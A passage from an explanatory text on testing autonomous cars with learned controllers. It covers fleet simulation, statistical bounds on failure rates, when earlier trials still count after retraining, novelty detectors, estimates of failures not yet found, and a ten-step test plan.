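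A fleet simulation should use more vehicles than the planned fleet and include events that affect all of them at once, such as a power cut, a lost network connection or a faulty software update. It should also let stopped cars block others, because a queue then grows faster than the formula for operators predicts.

### How many trials are enough

The designs described so far are meant to find failures, but they don't give the failure rate in service, because an engineer or a program chose the test situations. To estimate that rate, engineers have to draw trials at random from the conditions the machine will meet.

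If the machine fails in a share $p$ of trials, the probability that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which this probability is below 5%. The limit is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, engineers need three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

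Road tests of that size are rarely practical, but simulations can be. If each trial takes three minutes, as in the study of the taxiing aircraft, three million trials would take 17 years on one computer or about six days on 1,000. But the result applies only to the simulated machine. If the simulator leaves out the half second that the brakes need to build up pressure, more trials won't correct the error. Engineers still need real tests to check the simulator, particularly during takeovers.

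The bound also no longer holds if engineers keep retraining until a version passes. A version that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. If engineers try five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 90%. They should settle on a version before the final trials and report every version they tested, including those that failed.

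### Whether old trials still count

Strictly speaking, the trial count returns to zero with every retraining, because the earlier trials tested a different controller. A small update often changes little, but even a small chance that it has made the controller worse can greatly raise the expected failure rate. Suppose three million trials have shown that the old version fails less than once in a million trials, and there is a 1% chance that retraining has raised the rate to one in 1,000. This possibility alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001 to the expected failure rate. That is one in 100,000, or ten times the old limit.

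An old trial still counts in full if the new version would have issued the same command in every cycle, because the trial would have ended the same way. Retraining usually changes almost every command at least slightly, so few old trials will still count. Comparing versions this way is more useful after a change to the monitor, which makes only a yes-or-no decision. If, given the recorded data, the new monitor would have made the same decisions throughout 2.9 million of the three million trials, engineers need to repeat only the other 100,000.

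When the learned controller is updated, tests of the fallback alone remain valid, as do proofs that cover every possible command of the learned controller. But engineers have to measure coverage and the margins after takeover again, since both depend on the learned controller. They can reuse the old scenarios and compare the two versions in parallel, as Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X and TCAS. Scenarios in which an earlier version failed deserve a separate list, because if engineers have trained the new version on them, success there is no evidence about its failure rate elsewhere.

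### Failures nobody imagined

Some monitors include a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. To test it, engineers withhold some known kinds of unusual object from training and measure how many the detector recognises as new. The result applies in service only if future novelties resemble the known ones. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. Because a neural network learns only the features that its training task requires, the detector may miss a new kind of object that differs from familiar ones in a respect that never varied in the training data.

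The National Academies conclude that a system in an open environment needs engineers to continually identify novelties, collect data on them and retrain it. Retraining conflicts with the need for millions of trials of an unchanged version. A company that retrains its system every month has to either complete the trials within the month or accept a weaker claim about the system's failure rate.

The problem with novelty detectors is part of a more general one, that tests can miss situations nobody imagined. A list of scenarios that experts write by hand will always miss them. An automated search can find them if people have imagined the ingredients. IEE's engineers knew about pedestrians, fog and cars ahead, but had not foreseen the four combinations that the researchers showed them. Random trials in real traffic don't require people to imagine even the ingredients, but they find rare situations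 very slowly. Tests are therefore still likely to miss rare situations with an ingredient that the simulator lacks. SafeDrive's simulations had a single pedestrian, so no search could have found a failure that needs two.

Engineers can partly estimate how many kinds of failure they have missed by comparing the results of two independent teams. The National Academies recommend a separate team for testing, and consider agreement between independent teams a sign that the requirements are valid. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of failure, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so its 15 are probably about half of all that exist. That suggests a total of 30, of which the teams have found 25. If the teams share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, the true total is higher.

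Engineers can make a similar estimate from service data. If they sort 200 takeovers by cause and six causes appear only once, the probability that the next takeover has a new cause is about 6/200, or 3%. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. It covers only events that the recorder captured, so engineers have to add accidents without a takeover from another source.

### A test plan for one car

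Suppose a company wants to release a fleet of cars with a learned controller, a monitor and an emergency-braking fallback. The company should look for faults before it estimates a failure rate, because every repair makes earlier trials partly obsolete.

1. **Set the limits.** A separate test team decides how many crashes and unnecessary takeovers are acceptable before anyone sees a result.
2. **Force takeovers.** The team starts the fallback from 60,000 saved states in the simulator and corrects the monitor's threshold.
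3. **Check the simulator.** On a closed track, the team provokes takeovers at several speeds and compares the delays and stopping distances with the simulated ones.
4. **Compare versions.** It runs the old and new controller, monitor and fallback in all eight combinations through the same 10,000 journeys.
5. **Cover the settings.** It runs the 183 tests that contain every set of four settings, each from several random starting points.
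6. **Disturb the connections.** On the car's own computer, it delays, repeats and drops data at different points in the control cycle.
7. **Search.** It runs 20 searches of 12 hours each for crashes that the learned controller alone would have avoided.
8. **Simulate the fleet.** It increases the number of cars from one to twice the planned fleet, on ordinary days and during power and network failures.
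9. **Estimate the rate.** After the engineers have repaired the faults and repeated the affected tests, they freeze every version, and the team runs three million new random journeys.
10. **Release a few cars.** The company records every takeover and adds new causes to the simulator. After each retraining, the team returns to step 2.
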